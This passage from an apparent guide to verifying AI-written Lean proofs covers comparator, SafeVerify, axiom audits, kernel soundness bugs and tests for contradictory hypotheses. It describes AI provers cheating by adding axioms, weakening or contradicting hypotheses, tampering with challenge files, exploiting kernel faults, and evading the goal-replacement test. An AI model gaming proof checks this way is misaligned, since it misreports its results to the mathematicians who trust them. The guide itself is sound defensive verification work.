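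1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox, which restricts what the running code can change on the computer.
2. A program called `lean4export` writes out the compiled challenge in a plain format.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both files, and that every definition behind the statement is the same too.
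5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel. With nanoda turned on, a fault in one kernel is not enough to let a bad proof through.

The sandbox is necessary because building a Lean file runs code. Without it, a tactic in the submission could open the challenge file and replace the target with an easier theorem. Reading the exported text instead of Lean's compiled files protects comparator. Compiled files contain memory pointers that Lean follows without checking, so a malformed file could take control of the program that loads it.

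Step 4 has to cover definitions because a submission could leave out Mathlib and define its own, weaker `Nat.Prime`. Comparator follows each name in the statement to its definition, then follows the names in that definition, and so on.

The comparison is syntactic, so comparator can reject a statement that is equivalent to the target but has a different internal form. Looser comparisons also raise some false alarms. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu described one that the Seed-Prover team used for its final results. It occasionally rejected a good proof because a standard header line, `open Classical`, had changed how Lean read the statement.

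Now suppose the prover renames each of the four variants `claim` and submits it. The export contains each theorem's full statement, including its hypotheses.

| Submission | Full statement | Where comparator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A | For every n, n² + n + 41 is prime | Step 5, because the proof uses the axiom `prime_values` |
| Variant B | For every n, if n is even and n is odd, then n² + n + 41 is prime | Step 4, because of the two extra hypotheses |
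| Variant C | For every n, if n² + n + 41 is prime, then n² + n + 41 is prime | Step 4, because of the extra hypothesis |
| Variant D | For every n, if n < 40, then n² + n + 41 is prime | Step 4, because of the extra hypothesis |

Variant A gets through step 4 because its statement is exactly the target. Steps 4 and 5 also catch the better-hidden assumptions. Step 4 rejects a hypothesis from a `variable` line, the type `Index` in place of ℕ, and a plus sign that stands for multiplication. Step 5 rejects a proof that depends on a `sorry`, even one in another file. DeepSeek's faulty proofs would have failed too, because comparator looks for the theorem in the compiled file, which didn't contain it.

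The prover can still use variant B as a lemma to prove the target, but it must then show that n is both even and odd. When the target statement is fixed, the prover can use a lemma only if it also proves any hypothesis it added to that lemma.

Comparator's guarantee depends on trusting Lean's logic, at least one kernel, the sandbox, comparator's own code, and the challenge file with everything it imports. It also requires that the user has not already compiled the submission on the same machine, since doing so could alter the challenge file. Boris Alexeev, who has formalized solutions to many Erdős problems with AI, objected in the same thread that people compile a proof many times while working on it. Rute answered that the rule guards against attacks more sophisticated than AI systems of the time could manage, and that it is enough to keep the challenge file somewhere safe and run the final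 check on a fresh machine. Rute wrote this in December 2025, before AI models had become good at finding kernel bugs, so using a fresh machine matters more now.

### SafeVerify and verify_proof

*SafeVerify*, by a developer known as GasStationManager, is older than comparator and works similarly. It takes a compiled target file and a compiled submission, replays both through the kernel and compares them. Each declaration in the target must appear in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and the submission may use only the three standard axioms. SafeVerify would reject the four variants for the same reasons as comparator.

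SafeVerify requires the user to trust more, however. The user compiles the submission without a sandbox, and SafeVerify loads the compiled file directly. It also replays only that file, not its imports, unless the user modifies the script. The submission's definitions must match the target's as well, except for any definition in the target that depends on a `sorry`. This exception can allow more changes than the target's author intended. If a finished definition g uses an unfinished definition f, the submission may change g as well as f.

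The company Axiom offers a faster check, `verify_proof`, as an online service. It takes the target and the submission as text and returns true or false, with error messages. For variant D, it would report that the theorem does not match the expected signature, and for variant A, that `prime_values` is not among the allowed axioms. Axiom's own example, a proof that 1 = 1, takes 160 milliseconds. Böving reported 20 seconds on one processor core for comparator, though that was for a solution to an Erdős problem and included rechecking Mathlib. `verify_proof` is fast because it trusts the Lean environment, which a submission can manipulate with its own code. For untrusted submissions, Axiom recommends also checking them with a tool that runs proofs in isolation.

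Some of its options also let assumptions back in. `permitted_sorries` lists lemmas that may remain unproved, and `verify_proof` ignores any forbidden axioms inside them. `allow_statement_axioms` accepts every axiom that the target file declares. With that option on, variant A would pass if `prime_values` were in the target file.

A more helpful option, `verify_negation`, also checks whether the submission disproves the target. A prover given the claim about n² + n + 41 can then get credit for submitting the counterexample n = 40.

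| | comparator | SafeVerify | verify_proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Two Lean files and a configuration file | Two compiled files | Two pieces of Lean text |
| Builds the submission in a sandbox | Yes | No, the user compiles it | Not designed for hostile code |
| Axioms allowed | Those on the user's list | The three standard ones, unless the user edits the script | The three standard ones, unless an option adds more |
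| Main things left to trust | The challenge file and its imports, the sandbox, one kernel | The target, the compiled files, the imports, the kernel | The target, and that the submission hasn't tampered with Lean |

All three tools allow the target to leave a definition blank, which is useful when the problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the question is which values of n make n² + n + 41 prime:

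```lean
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem solve : {n : ℕ | Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)} = answer := sorry
```

If the question is for which n the number n² + n + 41 is prime, a submission can define `answer` as the set of all such n. The proof then takes one step and passes every check, but the answer only restates the question. Lean's documentation shows the same trick with the Riemann hypothesis and requires an additional reviewer, possibly a human, for every definition left blank for the prover to fill in. For yes-or-no questions, this problem can be avoided by stating the claim itself as the target, which the prover must then prove or disprove.

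### Placeholders that nobody can cite

If a collection of open problems states them as theorems with `sorry` in place of a proof, a prover can cite one to prove another. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a large collection of this kind, started by Google DeepMind. One of its examples is the conjecture that Hadamard matrices (square matrices of 1s and −1s with mutually orthogonal rows) exist in every size 4k. If a file states this conjecture next to its first open case, k = 167, a prover that has to settle that case could cite the general conjecture and finish in one line.

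An axiom check would reject that proof because it depends on `sorryAx`. But many pipelines tolerate unfinished lemmas while a project is under way, and there the one-line proof could count as progress. It's safer to make the placeholder impossible to cite, which is what `proof_wanted` does:

```lean
proof_wanted prime_values (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)
```

The command comes from Batteries, a library that extends Lean's standard one. In earlier versions, Lean discarded the statement after checking it, so later proofs could not cite it. Since a 2026 change to Batteries, Lean keeps a private record of type `ProofWanted`. The record contains no proof, and Lean creates the record whether the statement is true or false. Another wanted theorem in the same file can refer to the record with special brackets, but Lean then adds the unproved statement to that theorem as an explicit parameter,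 where a reviewer can see it.

Comparator's challenge file needs an ordinary theorem with a `sorry`. This is safe because the solution is a separate file and `sorryAx` isn't on the list of permitted axioms.

### When the fixed statement is wrong

Comparator would have accepted variant D if the challenge file had included the hypothesis n < 40, and variant B if the file had required n to be both even and odd. Comparator only establishes that the prover's statement matches the one in the challenge file, so if that statement contains a mistake, every proof that passes has the same mistake in its statement.

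Erdős problem 124 is the best-known case. Thomas Bloom's website collects more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and volunteers have stated many of them in Lean. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on the Xena blog, Alexeev describes giving several that were still open to Harmonic's prover Aristotle one night in November 2025. By morning, Aristotle had proved problem 124.

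Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 was correct but surprisingly easy, about the level of a mathematical olympiad. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed the problem in 1996, in a version that was apparently still open. In 1997 Erdős restated it with different hypotheses in two problem collections, and Aristotle proved this easier version. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom confirmed that Erdős had asked the question in that form, and added that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. Alexeev thinks Erdős probably intended something else. Bloom said Erdős might have miswritten the problem, but called this pure speculation.

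The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Firsching and colleagues note that Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it. The weakness that mattered was already in Erdős's wording. Checking the Lean statement against the 1997 text would not have revealed it, because spotting it required knowledge of the 1996 paper.

Most errors are more mundane. Of the 291 faulty statements that Firsching and colleagues have corrected in their collection, 252 (87%) had errors introduced in translation, 23 had errors from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 had errors from the source itself. In one case, a definition said that a polynomial has odd coefficients if its i-th coefficient is odd for every natural number i. But every polynomial has coefficients of 0 beyond its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem that assumed this property would have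 been vacuous, and a prover could have exploited this without changing the target theorem.

Faulty statements don't always help the prover. Firsching and colleagues audited a fixed set of 100 statements, none of them open problems, and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. But a weakened statement is more likely than an impossible one to end up in a list of successes, so the maintainers inspect the statement by hand whenever someone reports a proof of an open conjecture.

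### Who should write and review the target

The prover shouldn't write the statement it has to prove, and Böving also warned against having a program extract the challenge file from untrusted AI output. Rute replied that many proofs arrive without a challenge file, so someone has to write one afterwards. In those cases, Rute suggested restating the theorem independently of the submission, then using the submitted proof to prove the restatement. If the submission depends on an extra hypothesis, proving the restatement this way will fail unless someone can prove the hypothesis.

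For well-known problems, a suitable target may already exist. Formal Conjectures contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved problems. The rest are mostly tests of the definitions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains a smaller set of 68 open Erdős problems that a prover may either prove or disprove. Public collections are useful because their statements exist before the proof. For example, the Lean proof of the result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in 2026 used the statement from Formal Conjectures, with changes only to things like imports and notation.

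Reviewers at Formal Conjectures must know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and contributors who introduce a definition should also prove simple facts about it. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition above. The maintainers also run provers on the statements to look for proofs and disproofs that are too easy. In their experience, these runs mostly find errors in the statements.

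Expert review is not enough to catch every mistake in a formal statement. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from the journal, and reviewed each one in depth. They then had AI models audit the files in three rounds, encouraging them to test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs. The audits found mistakes that the experts had missed in 11 of the 50 formalizations. Browning and colleagues fixed these before releasing the statements in August 2026, and by October nobody had reported another. By then, provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 on LeanEval, Lean's public leaderboard, where a solution counts only if comparator accepts it.

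In seven more papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption. One theorem bounds a threshold probability by an expression containing the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0, but the probability is positive, so the theorem needs the condition ℓ ≥ 2, which the paper doesn't state. A faithful target has to include it. Adding a hypothesis is therefore sometimes right, but somebody other than the prover should decide when. When a paper's intended meaning was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked its authors.

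A reviewed statement also needs a fixed version of Mathlib, because an update can change what the definitions used in the statement mean. Formal Conjectures publishes frozen snapshots for this purpose and corrects errors only in later ones. Anyone who uses an older snapshot should check whether the statement has since changed.

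## Listing the axioms a proof depends on

Many AI-written proofs come without a challenge file to compare them with. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them included some Lean code. Xena pointed out in November that nobody had yet tested that code systematically. The easiest test is comparator's axiom check, which anyone can run on its own with one command.

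### How an axiom audit works

Lean stores each theorem with its full statement and its finished proof, and both refer by name to other definitions and theorems. An axiom audit follows those names:

1. Start from the theorem and collect every name in its statement and proof.
2. Look up each name. If it belongs to an axiom, add the axiom to the list.
3. Collect the names that each of these items mentions in turn.
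4. Continue until no new names turn up.

In Lean, the command is `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. It finds an axiom ten files away as easily as one on the line above, and it leaves out any axiom that the theorem never uses. For the four variants, it gives:

```lean
#print axioms claim_A   -- includes prime_values
#print axioms claim_B   -- standard axioms only
#print axioms claim_C   -- standard axioms only
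#print axioms claim_D   -- standard axioms only
```

The axiom list exposes only Variant A, because the other variants put their assumptions in their theorem statements. If a prover turned `prime_values` into a hypothesis of Variant A, the list for that theorem would no longer show it. A pipeline that runs only the axiom audit therefore rewards provers for writing their assumptions as hypotheses.

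Large projects can automate the audit. The Equational Theories Project worked out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. When Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, asked how the project checked its results, David Renshaw replied that Lean automatically checked the axioms of every result with a certain tag. The project explicitly proved 10,657 implications and explicitly refuted 586,925, and a separate computation derived the rest from these. An axiom audit covers only theorems that exist in Lean, and Andrés Goens noted that users still had to trust the separate computation.

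A later library update can also bring in a new axiom. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the Lean Language Reference recommends storing the expected list beside the theorem:

```lean
/-- info: 'simpleEquality' depends on axioms: [propext] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms simpleEquality
```

The build then fails if the list ever changes.

### What the names on the list mean

Lean's three standard axioms do the following:

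- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so a proof can replace one with the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` is for quotients, where mathematicians treat related objects as the same. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour. The axiom makes the classes of two related objects equal.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is known not to be empty, without specifying which one. Together with the other two, it gives the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

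There is good reason to accept these axioms. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* recounts an earlier result that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when we assume that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. That result doesn't directly cover everything added in Lean 4. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

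If `sorryAx` is on the list, a proof is missing somewhere. This axiom proves any statement, including false ones. It appears once whether the gap is a trivial calculation or the entire theorem, so a reviewer should treat the theorem as unproved until someone has filled every gap.

Other names come from native evaluation. Lean's kernel can carry out a calculation by applying the rules of the logic step by step, but this is slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. It could check all forty cases of Variant D. The reader must then trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, along with every library annotation that makes the compiler replace a definition with faster code. If a replacement gives a different answer from the definition on even one input, native evaluation can prove something false.

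Up to version 4.28.0, such proofs depended on general axioms such as `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that gives each computation its own axiom, which asserts the computation's result. One example is `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, where `bv_decide` is a tactic for binary arithmetic. The tactic gets a certificate from an external solver and checks it with compiled Lean code, so a reader has to trust the checking code but not the solver.

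The new names make it easier to see which results a proof assumes, and a user can click on one to go to the tactic that produced it. But a short list of permitted names can no longer include them all. A script that accepts any name containing `_native` would also accept an axiom that a prover named that way, so it's safer to reject every axiom with such a name unless the project needs native evaluation. Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`.

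| Name on the list | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | The proof uses ordinary classical mathematics | Accept |
| `sorryAx` | At least one proof is missing | Treat the theorem as unproved |
| `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler`, or a generated name containing `_native` | The proof relies on the result of compiled code | Accept only if trusting the compiler is acceptable |
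| Anything else | Somebody declared an axiom | Find out where it came from and what it states |

### Deciding whether to accept another axiom

A reviewer who finds any other axiom should ask who stated it, whether it is a published result, and whether it has a model.

The prover may use an axiom supplied by the person who set the problem, since it is part of the problem, but the program has to confirm that the prover hasn't changed it. Axiom Math's `verify_proof` does this by requiring the submission to repeat the axiom with the same name and type. The program should by default reject any axiom the prover introduced.

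An exception may be reasonable if the axiom states a published theorem, since ordinary papers also rely on earlier results without reproving them. The reviewer should compare the axiom with the published wording, including every hypothesis. Even an exact copy can be false. Browning and colleagues found seven incorrect theorems in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

A published result can also be correct in its original setting and contradictory in Lean. The Lean Language Reference gives an example from Wadler's *Theorems for Free* (1989), a paper on programming languages. Suppose a function f works on lists with entries of any type. In the languages Wadler considers, f can rearrange, drop or repeat entries, but can't behave differently depending on their type. Applying f to a list and then converting every entry with another function g therefore gives the same result as converting the entries first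 and then applying f.

Lean's standard axioms allow a function whose behavior depends on the type of a list's entries. For example, f could return the empty list if the entries are natural numbers and return the list unchanged otherwise. Suppose a list has a single entry that is not a number, and g converts that entry to 42.

- Converting first gives the list [42], and f turns this into the empty list.
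- Applying f first leaves the list unchanged, and converting it gives [42].

Adding Wadler's rule as an axiom would make these two results equal, so Lean could prove anything. A reviewer who checked only that the rule had been published would have accepted it.

The best way to show that an axiom has a model is to build one in Lean, by defining the objects that the axiom mentions and proving that they behave as the axiom requires. The proof can then use these objects instead of the axiom. But a model only rules out a contradiction, and an axiom that assumes the result to be proved can also have a model.

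If a reviewer accepts an axiom, it helps to turn it into a hypothesis of the theorem. A theorem of the form "if this published result holds, then C" states only what was proved, and readers can see the condition without running an audit.

### The same audit in other systems

Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists axioms, lemmas left without a proof, and certain safety checks that a user has switched off. Excluded middle is not built into Rocq, so it appears on the list when a proof uses it as an axiom. If there is nothing to report, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context". A separate program, long known as coqchk, rechecks compiled files and can list the axioms they contain.

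Isabelle tracks oracles, which are procedures whose results it accepts without a proof from its kernel. The command `thm_oracles` lists every oracle a theorem depends on, including `sorry`. Axioms that a user adds with `axiomatization` aren't oracles and don't appear in the list, so the reviewer also has to search the source files for that command.

In Metamath, a system with very simple rules, the web page for each theorem in the main library lists the axioms and definitions the theorem depends on. A reader can therefore see whether a result needs the axiom of choice. Metamath's basic checker treats definitions as a kind of axiom, so other software has to check that they are harmless.

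| System | Where to find the list | What it contains | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `#print axioms` | Axioms, including `sorryAx` and those from native evaluation | The theorem's statement and definitions |
| Rocq | `Print Assumptions` | Axioms, unfinished lemmas and disabled safety checks | The theorem's statement and definitions |
| Isabelle | `thm_oracles` | Oracles, including `sorry` | The same, and any use of `axiomatization` |
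| Metamath | The theorem's web page | Axioms and definitions | The theorem's statement, and whether the definitions are sound |

### Why definitions are safer than axioms

Suppose a prover wants a function f that produces the values in the running example, and introduces it by axioms:

```lean
axiom f : ℕ → ℕ
axiom f_eq : ∀ n, f n = n^2 + n + 41
axiom f_prime : ∀ n, Nat.Prime (f n)
```

The second and third axioms contradict each other, because f(40) would have to be both prime and equal to 1681, which is 41². Either axiom is harmless without the other, since some function satisfies the second, and a function that always returns 2 satisfies the third.

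A definition avoids this:

```lean
def f (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n^2 + n + 41
```

Here f is only a new name for n² + n + 41. Any proof about f can be rewritten with that expression in its place, so the definition can't create a new contradiction. The prover has to prove `f_prime`, and will fail. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

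Definitions are safe only if the proof assistant checks them properly. If Lean accepted a function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. Lean rejects this definition because computing f(n) would never end.

Isabelle once missed a less obvious circle, as Kunčar and Popescu showed in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015). Isabelle lets users declare a constant first and define it later. It also lets them define a new type from a set of existing values. Kunčar and Popescu combined the two:

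1. Declare c, which will be either true or false.
2. Define a type T whose elements are the values "true" and c.
3. Define c to be the statement that T has two different elements.

If c is true, both values are "true", so T has only one element and c is false. If c is false, T has two elements and c is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, although nobody has added an axiom or used an oracle.

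Isabelle already checked for circular definitions but didn't follow dependencies through types. Kunčar and Popescu proved that a check that follows dependencies through both types and constants, and forbids overlapping definitions, keeps the system consistent. Isabelle's developers have since extended the check.

### Trusting the list and the display

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines receiving computer files that supposedly prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine can decide whether the files contain a valid derivation, but only a person can decide whether the derived statement is really Fermat's Last Theorem. To decide that, the reader needs to read the remaining assumptions, the statement and every definition it depends on, but doesn't need to go through the proof. Pollack adds that the reader must trust the tool that lists the assumptions, because the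 proof is too long to check by hand.

Lean's command for listing axioms can be wrong, and it is part of the user interface, not the kernel. Besides the fault in version 4.19.0 that hid a `sorry`, the release notes in the Lean Language Reference record a bug, since fixed, that made the command miss axioms mentioned only by other axioms, so it could leave `Lean.trustCompiler` off the list for a proof by native evaluation. For untrusted submissions, comparator's check is safer because it works from an exported copy of the proof.

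The theorem's display can also mislead. A checker works on a formula's internal structure, while a person reads printed text, and Pollack warns that a correct check is worthless if the reader misunderstands how the two correspond. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) develops this point by asking whether a system can correctly read back the formulas it prints, and shows that many proof assistants couldn't. In such a system, a true theorem can appear on screen as a false one. Wiedijk argues that a small change to the printing code would fix this.

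Lean's external checkers partly follow Pollack's approach. According to *Export format*, users don't need to trust the program that exports a Lean proof, because they can read the checked statements in the external checker's output. They still have to trust the checker's printing code.

Mark Adams argued for independent audits of large formal proofs in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), with Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, as the main example. Flyspeck used two proof assistants. Most of it was in HOL Light, whose final theorem has the form:

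*If the nonlinear inequalities hold and the classification of tame graphs is correct, then the Kepler conjecture is true.*

Many separate runs of HOL Light proved the inequalities, and Isabelle proved the classification. Both are conditions in the theorem's statement, so HOL Light's list of axioms contains neither. An auditor must therefore confirm that somebody proved each condition, and that the classification proved in Isabelle is the same one HOL Light assumes.

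Adams's method is to transfer the proof to HOL Zero, a small system designed to be trustworthy and to display formulas unambiguously. The auditor then inspects the axioms, definitions and final statement there, without trusting the people who wrote the original proof. In a mailing-list discussion with Makarius (2016), Adams added that readable proof scripts offer little assurance for proofs like Flyspeck, which rely heavily on highly automated steps.

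### When the kernel itself is wrong

A list with no unexpected axioms is little evidence that a proof is valid if the kernel has accepted an invalid proof. In July 2026, people working with AI found several faults in Lean's kernel that let it accept false statements. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That fault didn't affect proofs checked with comparator, and a corrected version of Lean came out on July 22.

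On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a programming error in Lean's kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that this error could be exploited even under comparator. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kiran Gopinathan reported the error on July 28 and that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

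The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list a second fault that could get past comparator if the user ran only the official kernel.

Pollack's remedy for a faulty checker is to check the proof again with a simple, independent checker. There is much less to read in that checker's code than in the proof, although this was not always so. Pollack repeats J Moore's remark that the code of NQTHM, an early prover, was for years longer than all the proofs it had checked. Lean's kernel is now thousands of times shorter than the largest proofs it checks.

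Paulson, who created Isabelle, is sceptical about independent checkers. He compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down. Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, and Paulson knew of no case of such a checker catching a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

De Moura draws a different conclusion from the same episode. Nanoda accepted the proof because Kumar used a week-old copy with an unrelated fault that its developer had already fixed. The proof needed two separate errors to pass both checkers, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a specialised AI system to search for more errors in the official kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. This is good evidence for independent checkers, though it comes from a deliberate search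 rather than from false proofs found in ordinary use.

A second checker is more useful the more independent it is of the first. Carneiro's checker, Lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because that part of its code was translated from the kernel's. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that users of an external checker still have to trust Lean's logic, the checker's developers and the compiler used to build it.

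Lean has shipped with four additional kernels since version 4.35.0 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them. One is con-leche, the checker that Lean users turned to for the Riemann hypothesis. AI models wrote it under Breitner's supervision and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. Another kernel, con-ron, is a Rust translation of con-leche that guards against errors in Lean's compiler, which con-leche depends on.

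AI provers seem to cheat by exploiting a kernel fault much less often than by adding an axiom. By December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being explicitly asked.

Project size is becoming the main practical obstacle to rechecking. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. But one recent Lean project exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to that size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

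## Testing whether the assumptions contradict each other

Variant B passes an axiom audit even though it requires n to be both even and odd. Three tests can expose a contradiction like this. A reviewer can try to prove `False` from all the hypotheses together, or try to refute them one at a time. Both tests need only the theorem's statement, so the reviewer can run them before anyone attempts a proof. The third test, goal replacement, needs a finished proof but then takes only one more compilation.

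### Proving False from the hypotheses

The most direct test keeps the hypotheses, changes the conclusion to `False`, and looks for a proof. For variant B, this works:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : Odd n) : False := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h₁
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := h₂
  omega
```

Lean accepts the proof, so the hypotheses are certainly contradictory. It makes sense to try automatic tactics first, since they usually take seconds, and to call an AI prover only if they fail. Here `omega` fails by itself because it doesn't unpack the definitions of "even" and "odd", so the two `obtain` lines do that first.

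No such proof exists for variants C and D, since n = 0 satisfies the hypotheses of both. Variant A has no hypotheses, so the reviewer first has to turn its axiom, `prime_values`, into one. Setting n = 40 then gives the contradiction. The reviewer also has to turn any other non-standard axiom that an audit finds into a hypothesis before testing it.

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, used this test to clean the training data for DeepSeek's first prover. They had a language model translate 869,659 competition problems into Lean. Some of the translations were provable only because their hypotheses were contradictory. One assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, which is false for z = 1. In a step they called hypothesis rejection, Xin and colleagues had the prover try to derive `False` from each statement's hypotheses, and discarded the statement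 if it succeeded. After this step and a quality filter, 712,073 statements were left, but they don't report how many hypothesis rejection removed by itself.

A contradiction missed at this stage could cause errors in the next. At least 20% of the remaining statements were incorrect, so to save time the prover searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel, stopping when it found either one. This assumed that only one of the two could be proved. If the hypotheses are contradictory, both have proofs, and whichever the prover found first would have gone into the training data. Letting both searches continue would be slower, but it could expose contradictions, as it did with the logic puzzles that came out both True and False.

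### Refuting one hypothesis at a time

A narrower test is to try to prove that a single hypothesis can never hold. The search is smaller, and a success shows which hypothesis is at fault. This test works on the condition about complex numbers and on the axiom in variant A. It doesn't work on variant B, because some numbers are even and others are odd.

That is a serious limitation. The company Certora, which makes a verifier for blockchain programs, warns in Certora's *Checking Specifications* that real contradictions often come from combinations of requirements. The flawed CombiBench problem is an example. It concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b, which repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive whole number n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain how the Lean version went wrong:

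1. To express that N is minimal, the statement assumes that no natural number below N is a period of the word.
2. Zero is a natural number, and it is below N because N is greater than 2ⁿ. By line 1, zero is not a period.
3. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so under Lean's definition zero is a period of every word.

The corrected version considers only positive numbers below N. In the flawed version, the hypothesis in line 1 can be satisfied by itself, because when N = 0 there are no smaller numbers to rule out. The contradiction arises only when this hypothesis is combined with the requirement that N exceed 2ⁿ, so testing each hypothesis separately would have missed the fault.

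The CombiBench contradiction and the one about complex numbers both come from a hypothesis that begins "for every", and both appear when you substitute a single value, 0 in one and 1 in the other. Tactics such as `omega` generally don't substitute values into such hypotheses, so it's worth trying 0, 1 and −1 before calling a prover. These three values would miss the problem in Variant A, whose axiom first fails at 40.

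### Replacing the goal

If someone has already submitted a proof, the reviewer can check whether it depends on the conclusion at all. Mei and Douglas use this test in *Beyond LLM Judge*. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a statement called `VacQ`, about which Lean has no information, and compile the proof again. In variant B, the proof still compiles:

```lean
opaque VacQ : Prop

example (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : Odd n) : VacQ := by
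  exfalso
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h₁
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := h₂
  omega
```

Since the proof can't use anything about `VacQ`, it would also work for any other statement, including `False`. The hypotheses must therefore be contradictory.

The proofs of the other three variants stop compiling because nothing they use helps to prove `VacQ`. Variant A's proof cites an axiom about primes, variant C's returns a hypothesis about primes, and variant D's checks forty numbers for primality.

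An ordinary proof by contradiction doesn't cause a false alarm. After the replacement, the proof can assume only that `VacQ` is false, which doesn't help it reach a contradiction, so it fails to compile.

But the test is easy to evade. If variant B's proof began with the line `show Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)`, which only restates the goal, the proof would fail to compile with `VacQ` and the test would miss the contradiction. A prover could learn to add such a line, and many proofs begin by simplifying the goal anyway.

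| Variant | Proving `False` from all hypotheses | Refuting one hypothesis | Replacing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds at n = 40, once the axiom is a hypothesis | Succeeds in the same way | No alarm, because the proof breaks |
| B | Succeeds | Fails, because each hypothesis can hold alone | Alarm, because the proof still compiles |
| C | Fails, because n = 0 satisfies the hypothesis | Fails | No alarm |
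| D | Fails, because n = 0 satisfies the hypothesis | Fails | No alarm |

Variants C and D pass all three tests, as they should, because their hypotheses are consistent. Their faults are of other kinds.

Mei and Douglas added goal replacement because of the contradictory hypotheses about Fresnel integrals in their formal version of the DLMF, the reference work on mathematical functions. The theorem concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the first quadrant, meaning the complex numbers x + iy with x and y both positive at which C is zero. The reference work lists these zeros in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version instead assumed a list that contained every such zero, in order of strictly increasing real part x. No such list exists:

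1. By a symmetry of C, if x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix.
2. Far along the sequence of zeros in the reference work, y gets as close to 0 as we like.
3. Swapping x and y in those zeros therefore gives other zeros with real parts as close to 0 as we like.
4. But the first zero in the Lean version's list must have the smallest real part of all, and that real part is positive. This contradicts line 3.

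Every language-model reviewer that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the statement, and its proof compiled. Among their checks, only goal replacement flagged it, but this isn't an independent success because they designed the check in response to this case. The case still shows why the test is useful. Proving `False` from the statement alone would have required the facts about zeros in lines 1 to 3, which `omega` and `simp` don't have. Goal replacement needed none of them, because the submitted proof already contained the argument.

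### Older versions of the same tests

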